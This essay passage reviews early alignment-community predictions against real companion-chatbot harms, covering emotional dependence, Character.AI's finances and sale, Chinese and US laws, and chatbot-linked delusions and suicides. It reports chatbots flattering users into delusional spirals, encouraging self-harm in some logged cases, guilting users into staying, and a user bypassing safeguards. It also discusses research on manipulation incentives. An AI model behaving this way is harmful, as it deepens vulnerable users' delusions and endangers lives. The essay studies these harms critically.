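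Protest alone doesn't prove dependence. People also complain when a newspaper drops a crossword, and some of GPT-4o's defenders liked the way it wrote. Many of these users were adults who knew they were talking to a machine and said it had helped them. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told Fu that when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and had no friends her age there, she needed someone experienced who could tolerate her, "and AI did the work". Still, grieving for days and trying to resurrect the model fit the definition of emotional dependence better than ordinary annoyance does.

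These episodes also show that emotional dependence is hard to remedy. Taking the product away hurts the attached users whom the change is meant to protect, but giving in to their protests keeps the attachment going. Barnes had imagined companies getting their companions to plead against regulation, but the users in 2023, 2025 and 2026 protested without such prompting. A gradual withdrawal would be kinder. ByteDance went some way towards this by giving users of its Doubao chatbot three months to move their data, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

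### Two hours a day, 44 cents a month

Barnes assumed that companion chatbots would make money, and that companies would therefore work hard to keep users attached. Character.AI is the best test of this because its bankruptcy made its financial accounts public.

Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. It let people talk to imitations of fictional characters and celebrities, or invent their own. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in March 2023, and in August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire its founders (Liu, 2026, *一家AI明星公司申请破产*). After families sued over teenagers' suicides, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

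*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) examines a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams. He said the service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. An earlier chief executive, whom Liu quotes, had claimed more than 20 million users and an average of 75 minutes. If both averages cover all monthly users, the total time hardly changed, falling from about 1.5 billion minutes a day to 1.44 billion. This could be because casual users left and devoted ones stayed, although the two executives may have counted differently.

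In August 2026 all this attention earned Character.ai $5.3 million, or 44 cents per user, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so its costs were around $14 million. Computing made up 45 per cent of that, about $6 million, which was more than the company's entire revenue. Legal bills added to the losses, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company admitted the business was unsustainable even without them.

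A social media company can show somebody another hour of videos at very little cost. A companion chatbot has to compute each reply, so the company may lose money on a free user who can't stop talking. Barnes didn't consider this limit on companions. It may not last, because the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen quickly, and large companies can pay for a companion out of other income.

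The move into advertising partly fits Barnes's pessimistic version. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, but advertising earns more the longer people stay. Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025, and its monthly advertising revenue grew fivefold in thirteen months. But the adverts came through outside ad networks, and the accounts show no sign that brands paid to have the characters themselves recommend things. Such paid recommendations were the more worrying part of the prediction, because people might take a companion's recommendation as a friend's advice.

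Users also remained attached to Character.AI's characters after the company went bankrupt. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform on 2 December, at a little over $32 million. Disney, which had once ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters, won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. A court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. The new owner would receive users' chat histories along with the app, so that people could keep talking to the same characters.

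Those histories contain things that people may have told nobody else. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on what a buyer could do with the data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found in November that the company's standard sale contract for bidders included none of them. The company has since said that it will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s, and that the buyer wants the platform, not the data. Barnes worried about who would control a companion's opinions, but the essay doesn't discuss the related question of who would get the companion's memories if the company were sold.

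### Laws against dependence

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional attachment to chatbots. Regulators published draft rules in late December 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described as a marked expansion of Chinese AI policy beyond its early focus on controlling content. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, but not customer service, office assistants or educational tools.

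Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes the rules. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, produce pornographic content for anyone, or cater to users of any age so excessively that those users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. If users show signs of dependence, the company must remind them that they are talking to AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also display how long the user has been talking. The fines are small, at most about $30,000 when someone's life or health has suffered, but regulators can also order a service to close.

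Adults in China can still legally have an AI lover, provided the conversation stays decent, so Barnes's central prediction was wrong in that respect. Many adults lost theirs anyway, because the biggest companies removed personalised companions for everyone instead of working out what the law allowed. ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, a sister app built around such characters. Other apps reported a rush of new users, many of whom may well have moved to services with weaker safeguards.

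Barnes deserves further credit for giving a reason to expect Beijing to act. China had already restricted video games and censored media that did not promote traditional family values. Many Chinese people now suspect a similar motive, that the government wants women to have children instead of virtual boyfriends, though officials cite mental health and addiction. In the pessimistic scenario, people in the West are vaguely aware that Chinese chatbots are more ruthless in creating emotional dependence, but do nothing about it. By 2026, however, it was China that had a national rule against creating dependence in adults, while the United States had none.

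American laws concentrate on children and suicide. California's first law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, requires companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people that they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, according to the California Governor's Office (2025) and Just Security. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must block sexually explicit material and suggest a break every three hours. From July 2027, companies must also report how often they refer users to crisis services, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter proposal that would have barred minors from some kinds of chatbot. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to help and remind them that they are talking to a computer.

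A reminder every three hours to take a break is a weak defence against dependence. The average Character.AI user in 2026 spent two hours a day on the service, and a child who did that in one sitting would never see the reminder.

California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed a set of laws that includes limits on children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies will also face penalties for harming children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Nationally, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and limit chatbots that act as companions. Almost a year later, the order had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

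Adults are a harder problem for legislators. Just Security argues that American law should treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age, but concedes that what is harmless comfort for one person may be dependence for another. A rule based on a chatbot's design seems easier to defend than one based on a user's attachment. Forbidding companion chatbots to ignore a goodbye would take nothing away from contented users, whereas cutting off everyone who talks for three hours a day would punish isolated people as well as dependent ones.

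### Warnings from outside the alignment community

People outside the alignment community saw this harm earlier and described it more fully than anyone inside it. In the 1960s, Weizenbaum watched his secretary confide in ELIZA. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT who once taught a course with Weizenbaum, spent decades studying how people respond to machines that seem to care about them. In *Alone Together* (2011), she described children who worried about their Furbies and elderly people who confided in Paro, a robot seal. She feared that people would settle for machines that offered company without the demands of friendship, and then find other people too much trouble.

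Fifteen years later, Ibrahim and colleagues tested something close to Turkle's claim and found that a flattering chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions. So far, Turkle seems to have been right about the direction of the effect on ordinary users, but perhaps overestimated its size.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind gave a more technical warning in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, published in December 2021, the same month as Barnes's essay. They listed 21 risks, several of which came from conversation itself. If a system seems human, they argued, people may rely on it too much, trust it with private information and become easier to manipulate. This warning came only partly from outside the alignment community, since some of the paper's contributors also worked on alignment. But they treated human-likeness as a hazard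 in products that companies were about to sell, even if the system wasn't especially capable and had no aims of its own.

The outsiders' explanation starts with the user, who responds to anything that seems to listen. Barnes also took this up, citing ELIZA and Replika as evidence that a very weak system can create the illusion of a person. The alignment community mainly added an argument about incentives, which is that companies that measure engagement will end up with companions that are steadily harder to leave. Companions that cling when users say goodbye are some evidence for this, though nobody has traced the behavior to training. Users can become attached without such training. ELIZA had no reward signal, and OpenAI never set out to make GPT-4o anybody's friend. Much of Turkle's evidence came from robots with fur or faces, but typed words were enough for both Weizenbaum's secretary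 and Li Linlin to become attached.

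## Delusions and suicide: harms that were largely missed

Delusions and suicides are the most serious harms linked to chatbots, and the alignment community wrote very little about either before they happened. The best-known warning about delusions came from a Danish psychiatrist who had tried ChatGPT and felt uneasy about it.

### A psychiatrist's gut feeling

In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University Hospital published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He asked whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of touch with reality. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), Østergaard reasoned that a chatbot seems alive although the user knows it is a machine, and that this contradiction might unsettle a vulnerable person, especially if the chatbot went along with far-fetched ideas. He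 also pointed out that hardly anyone understands how these systems work, which leaves plenty of room for paranoid explanations.

He described some imaginary patients. One believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another that he and ChatGPT had worked out how to save the planet. The first is an old kind of delusion, now about a chatbot. In 1919, psychiatrists were already describing patients who felt controlled by an "influencing machine". The second is newer, because a chatbot can help a patient develop his theory, which radio and television never did.

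Østergaard had no verified cases to report. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him saying the idea began as a "gut feeling". Over the next two years, users and their relatives wrote to him about very long conversations that had turned odd ideas into firm convictions. In a second editorial, in August 2025, he put more of the blame on the flattery that chatbots learn from users' feedback.

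He named the harm and the people most at risk, and was proved right within two years. But he was forecasting only a short time ahead, about a product that already had some 100 million users, and he did not quantify the risk. His explanation was also only partly right. He emphasized the contradiction between a chatbot's lifelike manner and its being a machine, and treated the chatbot's agreement with users as something that made matters worse. Later accounts attribute the harm mainly to that agreement and give the contradiction little weight.

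By then a suicide had already been linked to a chatbot. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of talking about climate change with a chatbot on an app called Chai. That July, a London court heard about Jaswant Singh Chail, who had broken into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. The judge later found that Chail had been psychotic. The break-in took place on Christmas Day 2021, in the same month that Barnes published the essay on persuasion.

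People who tested conversational software had raised the subject of suicide years before. Miner and colleagues (2016) found that phone assistants such as Siri responded inconsistently to users who said they wanted to kill themselves. In October 2020 the French company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical adviser, and it told a pretend patient that he should kill himself. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Emily Dinan and colleagues (2021) described two dangers that closely fit the later cases. In the "yea-sayer effect", a chatbot agrees with something harmful the user has said. In the "impostor effect", it gives unsafe advice in an emergency, for example to someone considering self-harm. Dinan worked at Facebook, and the group wanted to make ordinary chatbots safe to release.

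### Hints inside the alignment community

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes mentioned the delusions that brain damage can cause, then suggested that "who to trust" might be "quite close to these 'natural' delusions" and so easy for an AI to manipulate, and that this might partly explain cults. This is a good description of people who later treated ChatGPT as an oracle, but Barnes raised the idea only tentatively, in a single sentence that uses "maybe" twice.

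Cults appear again in the essay's central scenario for 2031. A few people with money or technical skill build AI personas to recruit followers, and 1 per cent of the population has given money to such a cult or regularly chats with its AI. Barnes expected some of the founders to be technology workers who had "gone kind of crazy" and talked about AI sentience. In this scenario a human leader uses the AI on others, whereas the people who came to harm after 2023 mostly had no leader and arrived at their revelations alone, while using an ordinary commercial product.

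The most concrete hint is Barnes's report that some Replika users in 2021 already believed the app was sentient. They advised others to shut it down properly after use, because their own Replika had told them it suffered when left alone. These users had picked up a false belief from a chatbot. Barnes took this as a sign of how easily people bond with weak systems, and didn't ask what would happen to users who were already unwell.

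Kokotajlo's 2021 story has one relevant sentence, in the part about 2024. Enthusiasm for chatbots fades partly because of the stereotype of "the naive basement-dweller whose only friend is a chatbot" and who thinks it is conscious. Kokotajlo added that the stereotype had some basis in reality. The story correctly predicts that some lonely people would believe their chatbots were conscious, but it presents them as an embarrassment to the industry and doesn't say whether they come to any harm.

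In January 2023, seven months before Østergaard's editorial, a LessWrong contributor posted *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*. The writer had become infatuated with a Character.AI persona within days, despite understanding how language models worked, and warned that the same would happen to others. The post is the clearest early statement from within the community, but it describes infatuation rather than delusions or suicide, and it is mostly a personal account, not a prediction.

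None of the alignment community's well-known writings from before ChatGPT predicted that ordinary users would become psychotic or kill themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. An obscure comment thread may contain a better forecast.

### How a delusion grows in conversation

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) gave an early, detailed account of the process. In a *folie à deux*, two people share a delusion and keep strengthening it in each other. Dohnány's group included two psychiatrists who had seen something similar happen between chatbots and patients with emerging psychosis or mania. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence and mentions an Ontario man who went through most of it in three weeks.

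An Ontario man with no psychiatric diagnosis began by using ChatGPT to help with his son's schoolwork, then offered it a speculation about mathematics. He became convinced that he had discovered a groundbreaking formula. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that he asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether he was deluded, and that it reassured him. A chatbot that has learned to please tends to call a speculation like his promising, so the user explains it further. The chatbot then elaborates, adding technical vocabulary, possible applications and sometimes invented facts. To the user, the idea now looks like a joint project that someone knowledgeable has checked.

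Isolation makes this worse. Someone who works through the night on a discovery sees less of the friends who might have doubted it, and those friends seem unsupportive compared with the chatbot. Lack of sleep can itself bring on mania or psychosis. The Ontario man slept badly and lost his appetite.

The length of a conversation matters because a language model writes each reply as a likely continuation of the earlier messages, which the software gives it again every time. If those messages are two hundred pages of a user announcing discoveries and an assistant admiring them, more admiration is a likely continuation. Starting a new conversation normally removes this history, but memory features can carry some of it over.

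Safeguards are weakest in these conditions. Dohnány and colleagues point out that companies often test their models with short, scripted conversations, while real ones can go on for days. Filters look for alarming statements, such as an explicit threat of suicide, but a delusion can develop without any single message that would trigger them.

The Ontario man finally described his theory to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that the chance that it was real was close to zero. Gemini may have been the better model, but its input also didn't include the previous three weeks of conversation.

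Dohnány and colleagues tested whether the influence runs both ways by simulating 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot whose manner ranged from inquisitive to paranoid. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. The experiment shows that this model adapts to a paranoid partner, but it provides little evidence about people, because a language model also played the user.

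In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to show that even a perfectly rational simulated user, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, can fall into such a spiral. Preventing the chatbot from making false claims didn't remove the danger, and neither did telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic.

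An invented example shows why a ban on false claims isn't enough. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his theory is right, which is odds of 1 to 9. Four facts support the theory, each doubling the odds, and six count against it, each halving them. All ten together would lower the odds to 1 to 36, or about 3 per cent. A chatbot that mentions only the four favourable facts raises the odds to 16 to 9, or 64 per cent, without lying. If the man suspects flattery, he should discount this, but he can't tell by how much because he doesn't know how many facts the chatbot left out.

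*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the label because in a true *folie à deux* one of the two people is psychotic, which a chatbot cannot be. It adds that nobody knows what diagnosis most of the people in the reported cases would receive. Dohnány's group would accept the first point, since they say they use "belief" only as shorthand for the role a chatbot plays. The second point is more serious, because mania, schizophrenia and an obsession with a bad theory call for different treatment.

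### Nineteen people's conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at real cases. The researchers obtained complete logs, many through a support group, from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message, and on a sample its labels matched the researchers' judgement 78 per cent of the time.

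By this count, 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. About half the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet. This somewhat resembles the cults Barnes described, though the would-be founder was also the victim. Another user kept a ritual message that brought back the chatbot's mystical persona in each new conversation.

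Conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people who intend to talk for a long time may be more likely to become romantic.

The researchers checked by hand every message the model had labelled as suicidal, and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases. They encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent, or roughly seven cases. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

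These logs are strong evidence of what happened in the conversations, but they can't show how unusual it was. The researchers kept only logs with signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group of people who used a chatbot as much and stayed well. GPT-4o probably also told many contented users that their ideas were historic.

### Patients in two health systems

Medical records give a better idea of how common this is. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the clinicians linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 patients, or about one in 7,700. Another 28 had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it.

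Of the 28 chatbot users, 17 (61 per cent) were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with eight people (29 per cent) in the other group. Chatbots may be most dangerous at the start of an illness, but people in a first episode may also be more likely to use them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that these people often search the internet for an explanation of what they are experiencing, and they may now ask a chatbot instead. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, described such patients as "hungry for answers". Both interpretations could be right, because the people who most want an explanation may also be the ones most harmed by a bad one.

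The chatbot rarely seems to have started the illness. It worsened existing symptoms in 64 per cent of the cases, and in 21 per cent it was the subject of the delusion. That leaves at most about four patients in whom it might have triggered new symptoms. The rating system used for these categories has not been clinically validated, and a doctor who meets a patient in crisis can easily miss what came earlier.

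Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this with the model's flattery. The timing is suggestive, but the number of people using ChatGPT also grew several times over in those two years, and psychiatrists began asking patients about it.

A Danish study that Østergaard worked on found a higher rate, about one in 1,400. The researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and identified 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. They also counted harms other than delusions, such as self-harm, and their patients came from specialist psychiatric services, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Both are probably too low, because they include only people whose doctors mentioned a chatbot in their notes.

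Clinicians' impressions are weaker evidence, but they cover people whom such searches miss. *The New York Times* collected the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* describes one of them, a forensic psychiatrist in California who had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in a year. In two of those cases, conversations with a chatbot had intensified delusions before the crime.

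In individual cases, the causes can be hard to separate. *You're Not Crazy*, one of the first clinical reports, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged her and assured her she wasn't crazy. She had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

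### Newer models and longer conversations

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, so they test the models instead. Most such tests use invented users, but *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 extracts from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. The researchers gave these extracts to newer models and scored each model's reply at every point.

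Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-4o gave delusional replies, such as endorsing the user's delusion or claiming to be sentient, 50 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-5.4. Other companies' models had higher rates, with 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70 per cent for one version of Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63 per cent of the replies that the researchers scored on this measure, and a small Qwen model did so in only 5 per cent.

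When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the start of the extracts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30 to 41 per cent. This supports what Dohnány's group said about long conversations, and it means that a product could pass a test that uses twenty-message conversations and still be dangerous.

The test can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have led anyone out of a delusion, because a model's better reply never changes what the user does next. The researchers chose the extracts because the original replies were bad, which makes any new set of replies look like an improvement. GPT-4o itself did much better on the second attempt.

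OpenAI had reported similar progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), saying that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 per cent. But *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) warns that a chatbot that identifies a delusion but continues the conversation may undermine its own advice, because the user already sees it as an ally.

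### Half a million people a week

In the same announcement, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with 800 million users, the two groups come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The groups overlap, and the figures are as rough as the company's estimate of emotional attachment. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so the same rates would give 700,000 and 1.5 million.

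These figures count ChatGPT users in trouble, most of whom may have been in trouble without it. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical, schizophrenia alone would affect more than 2.6 million of the 800 million, nearly five times the number OpenAI detected.

A LessWrong post on base rates made this objection in July 2025, when the first wave of newspaper stories appeared. It quoted a rough calculation that one person in 444 is prone to religious delusions, so a billion chatbot users would include about 2.25 million such people. Some of them would become delusional in any given month, some while using a chatbot. Reporters could therefore find plenty of alarming cases even if chatbots had no effect.

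The objection explains why anecdotes prove little about frequency, but not why the chatbot supplies the next piece of the delusion in the logs. A man who was going to become psychotic anyway can still become more psychotic, or take longer to get help, because a chatbot was available at any hour to agree with him.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate how common AI-related psychosis is. In August 2025 he asked his readers whether anyone close to them had developed it, and more than 4,000 replied. He estimated that it affected about one person in 10,000 a year on a loose definition, and one in 100,000 if he counted only people with no earlier sign of illness. His readers and their friends are not typical of the population, and readers may not know about every breakdown among people close to them. The survey is still one of very few attempts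 to estimate the rate in the general population.

If the stricter figure is right, the effect would be nearly impossible to see in national statistics. Roughly 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. One more case per 100,000 would be an increase of about 4 per cent, and changes in diagnosis or drug use could easily produce a change that size. Among 800 million users, it would still mean 8,000 more people a year.

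The direction of causation is just as uncertain. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that people who are becoming ill use chatbots more, and that this then makes them worse. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" that chatbots cause delusions in some people, but called his opinion uninteresting until someone had tested it. He proposed clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments on how volunteers' thinking changes as they talk to a chatbot. The evidence so far makes it likely that chatbots worsen some psychoses, but there is much weaker evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

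### The suicide cases

Two deaths made chatbots and suicide a public issue. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders and Google that October, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged that the company had designed a product that drew her son into an emotional and sexualised relationship with a character, and had failed to protect him when he mentioned suicide. In his last exchange, he told the character that he would come home to it, and it urged him to do so, in words that a filter for suicidal language would not catch.

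The company argued that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept this at that stage and let most of the case go ahead. In January 2026 the defendants told the court they had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

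Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* that August. They alleged that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that over some months it discussed suicide with him in detail and discouraged him from telling his mother. They also alleged that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened, and that the company had cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o.

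In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. The two accounts are compatible on one point, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and, in the same months, be the reason that someone doesn't talk to his family. Seven more suits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions or dependence.

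In June 2026, the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reported that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users. Florida sued the company the same month, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states. It was also facing more than a dozen private suits.

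The states may have an easier task than the families, because they don't necessarily have to prove that a product caused any particular death to show that the company misled the public about its safety. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is very hard. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or nearly 14,000 a week. If a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT, about 1,400 of its users would die by suicide every week even if it had no effect on anyone. A family's case therefore has to rest on what the chatbot wrote and what the company knew.

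Companies often know about these harms but don't always manage to act on them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing conversations it had to review. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents after the Raine case, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts did not reach parents.

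### Suicides that chatbots may have prevented

Chatbots have also probably kept some people alive. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3 per cent) said the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. They were lonelier than typical students, and many had nobody else to talk to at the time.

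The Replika survey had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass by themselves. People whom Replika had failed were also less likely to answer the survey. The evidence is better for milder problems. In a randomised trial that Moore, Anthis and colleagues cite, adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder improved more with a chatbot built for therapy than people on a waiting list did. That doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot prevents suicide. In Barnes's optimistic scenario for 2026, governments might classify any chatbot that acts like a therapist as a medical device, which would have required such evidence. Medical-device rules mostly don't apply to general-purpose chatbots, because companies don't sell them as medical products.

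When someone dies, reporters can find a transcript, grieving parents and sometimes a lawsuit, but someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot and goes to bed leaves nothing for them to find. Chatbots could be preventing more suicides than they cause, or the reverse. If 10 million people talked to a chatbot about suicide in a year, and it dissuaded one in 5,000 and tipped one in 10,000 the other way, it would prevent 2,000 suicides and cause 1,000. If the two rates were reversed, it would cause 1,000 more suicides than it prevented. Nobody has data precise enough to tell these cases apart. Even if chatbots prevented more suicides than they caused, that wouldn't excuse a company for failing to fix the conversations that go wrong.

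### Why the field looked elsewhere

Alignment researchers knew most of what they needed to predict these harms: that training on approval produces flattery, that users mistake weak programs for people, and that absurd beliefs can feel certain. They mostly didn't connect these facts, and the main reason seems to be how they thought about influence.

In their scenarios, an AI or whoever controls it must persuade someone of a belief it has chosen. Barnes had noted that this is difficult, so the danger would arise only once AI became capable enough. But in most of the reported cases, the belief came from the user, and the chatbot only had to agree and add detail. GPT-4o could do this for anyone, and Replika had done it for Chail with far less ability. Researchers who measured danger by persuasive skill would have rated both systems as harmless.

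They also had typical people in mind, as in Barnes's tests, or unusually confident ones, as in Yudkowsky's role-plays. A psychiatrist thinks first of the people least able to resist, and Østergaard could see the risk just by imagining his own patients using ChatGPT.

A third reason is scale. Many in the community were trying to prevent human extinction, and Barnes warned that most other threats were distractions from the biggest ones. By that standard, a harm to one user in 10,000 is very small. This was a deliberate choice of priorities, and someone who thinks extinction is likely could still defend it. But it gave the people who best understood how the models learned to flatter little reason to ask a psychiatrist what flattery might do.

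The alignment research that came closest to anticipating these harms was an experiment in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot that singled out the gullible 2 per cent of users. The mechanism matched the real cases, and the victims nearly did. But the research appeared only in November 2024, nine months after Setzer's death and about five months before the GPT-4o update.

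## Manipulation with and without an aim

Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagined an AI that manipulates people to get something, usually its freedom or more power. The chatbots that fed people's delusions don't seem to have had an aim, which raises the question of whether manipulation requires one.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Micah Carroll, who also led the simulation that penalised feeds for changing users' tastes, worked with Alan Chan and others on *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which examines how a system might manipulate people without its designers intending it to. They found that existing definitions draw on four criteria, but declined to combine these into their own definition because each criterion causes problems.

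A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that passes through the user's beliefs or mood. A chatbot trained on user ratings has such a path, because its replies affect the user's mood, which affects the rating. There is no such path for a model that does arithmetic and is graded by a program. Even when the incentive exists, the system may never learn the behaviour that would increase its reward. A model can also manipulate without an incentive, by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it was trained on.

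Carroll and Chan's group say a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour serves some objective, which doesn't require a mind. One way to look for intent is to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with people not to leave. Its developer could retrain it with simulated users who always leave at the same moment, whatever it writes. If the pleading disappears, the chatbot had probably learned it because it made users stay. If the pleading continues, the chatbot is more likely to be imitating fiction. Even if the pleading disappears, that wouldn't prove the chatbot plans anything, since training can produce an effective habit without any planning.

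Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. If they know, the system is persuading them when they agree to it and coercing them when they don't. Harm is the hardest criterion to apply, because it means comparing how someone fared with how they would have fared otherwise. Some manipulation may do good. For example, a form that registers people as organ donors unless they object takes advantage of their inertia, and many people approve of it.

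### Three cases

The criteria give different results for three kinds of behaviour.

| Criterion | Flattering chatbot | Companion that makes users feel guilty for leaving | Model that lies to complete a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if the company trains on approval | Yes, if the company rewards long conversations | Yes, if a false report can score as a success |
| Intent | Little sign of it | Unknown | The most likely of the three |
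| Covertness | High | Low | High |
| Harm | Slight for most users, severe for a few | Mostly annoyance, worse for dependent users | Depends on the task |

Flattery can look planned when it isn't. The simulated therapist consistently encouraged drug use only in gullible users, but a simple tendency to agree with people who write in a certain way would produce the same pattern.

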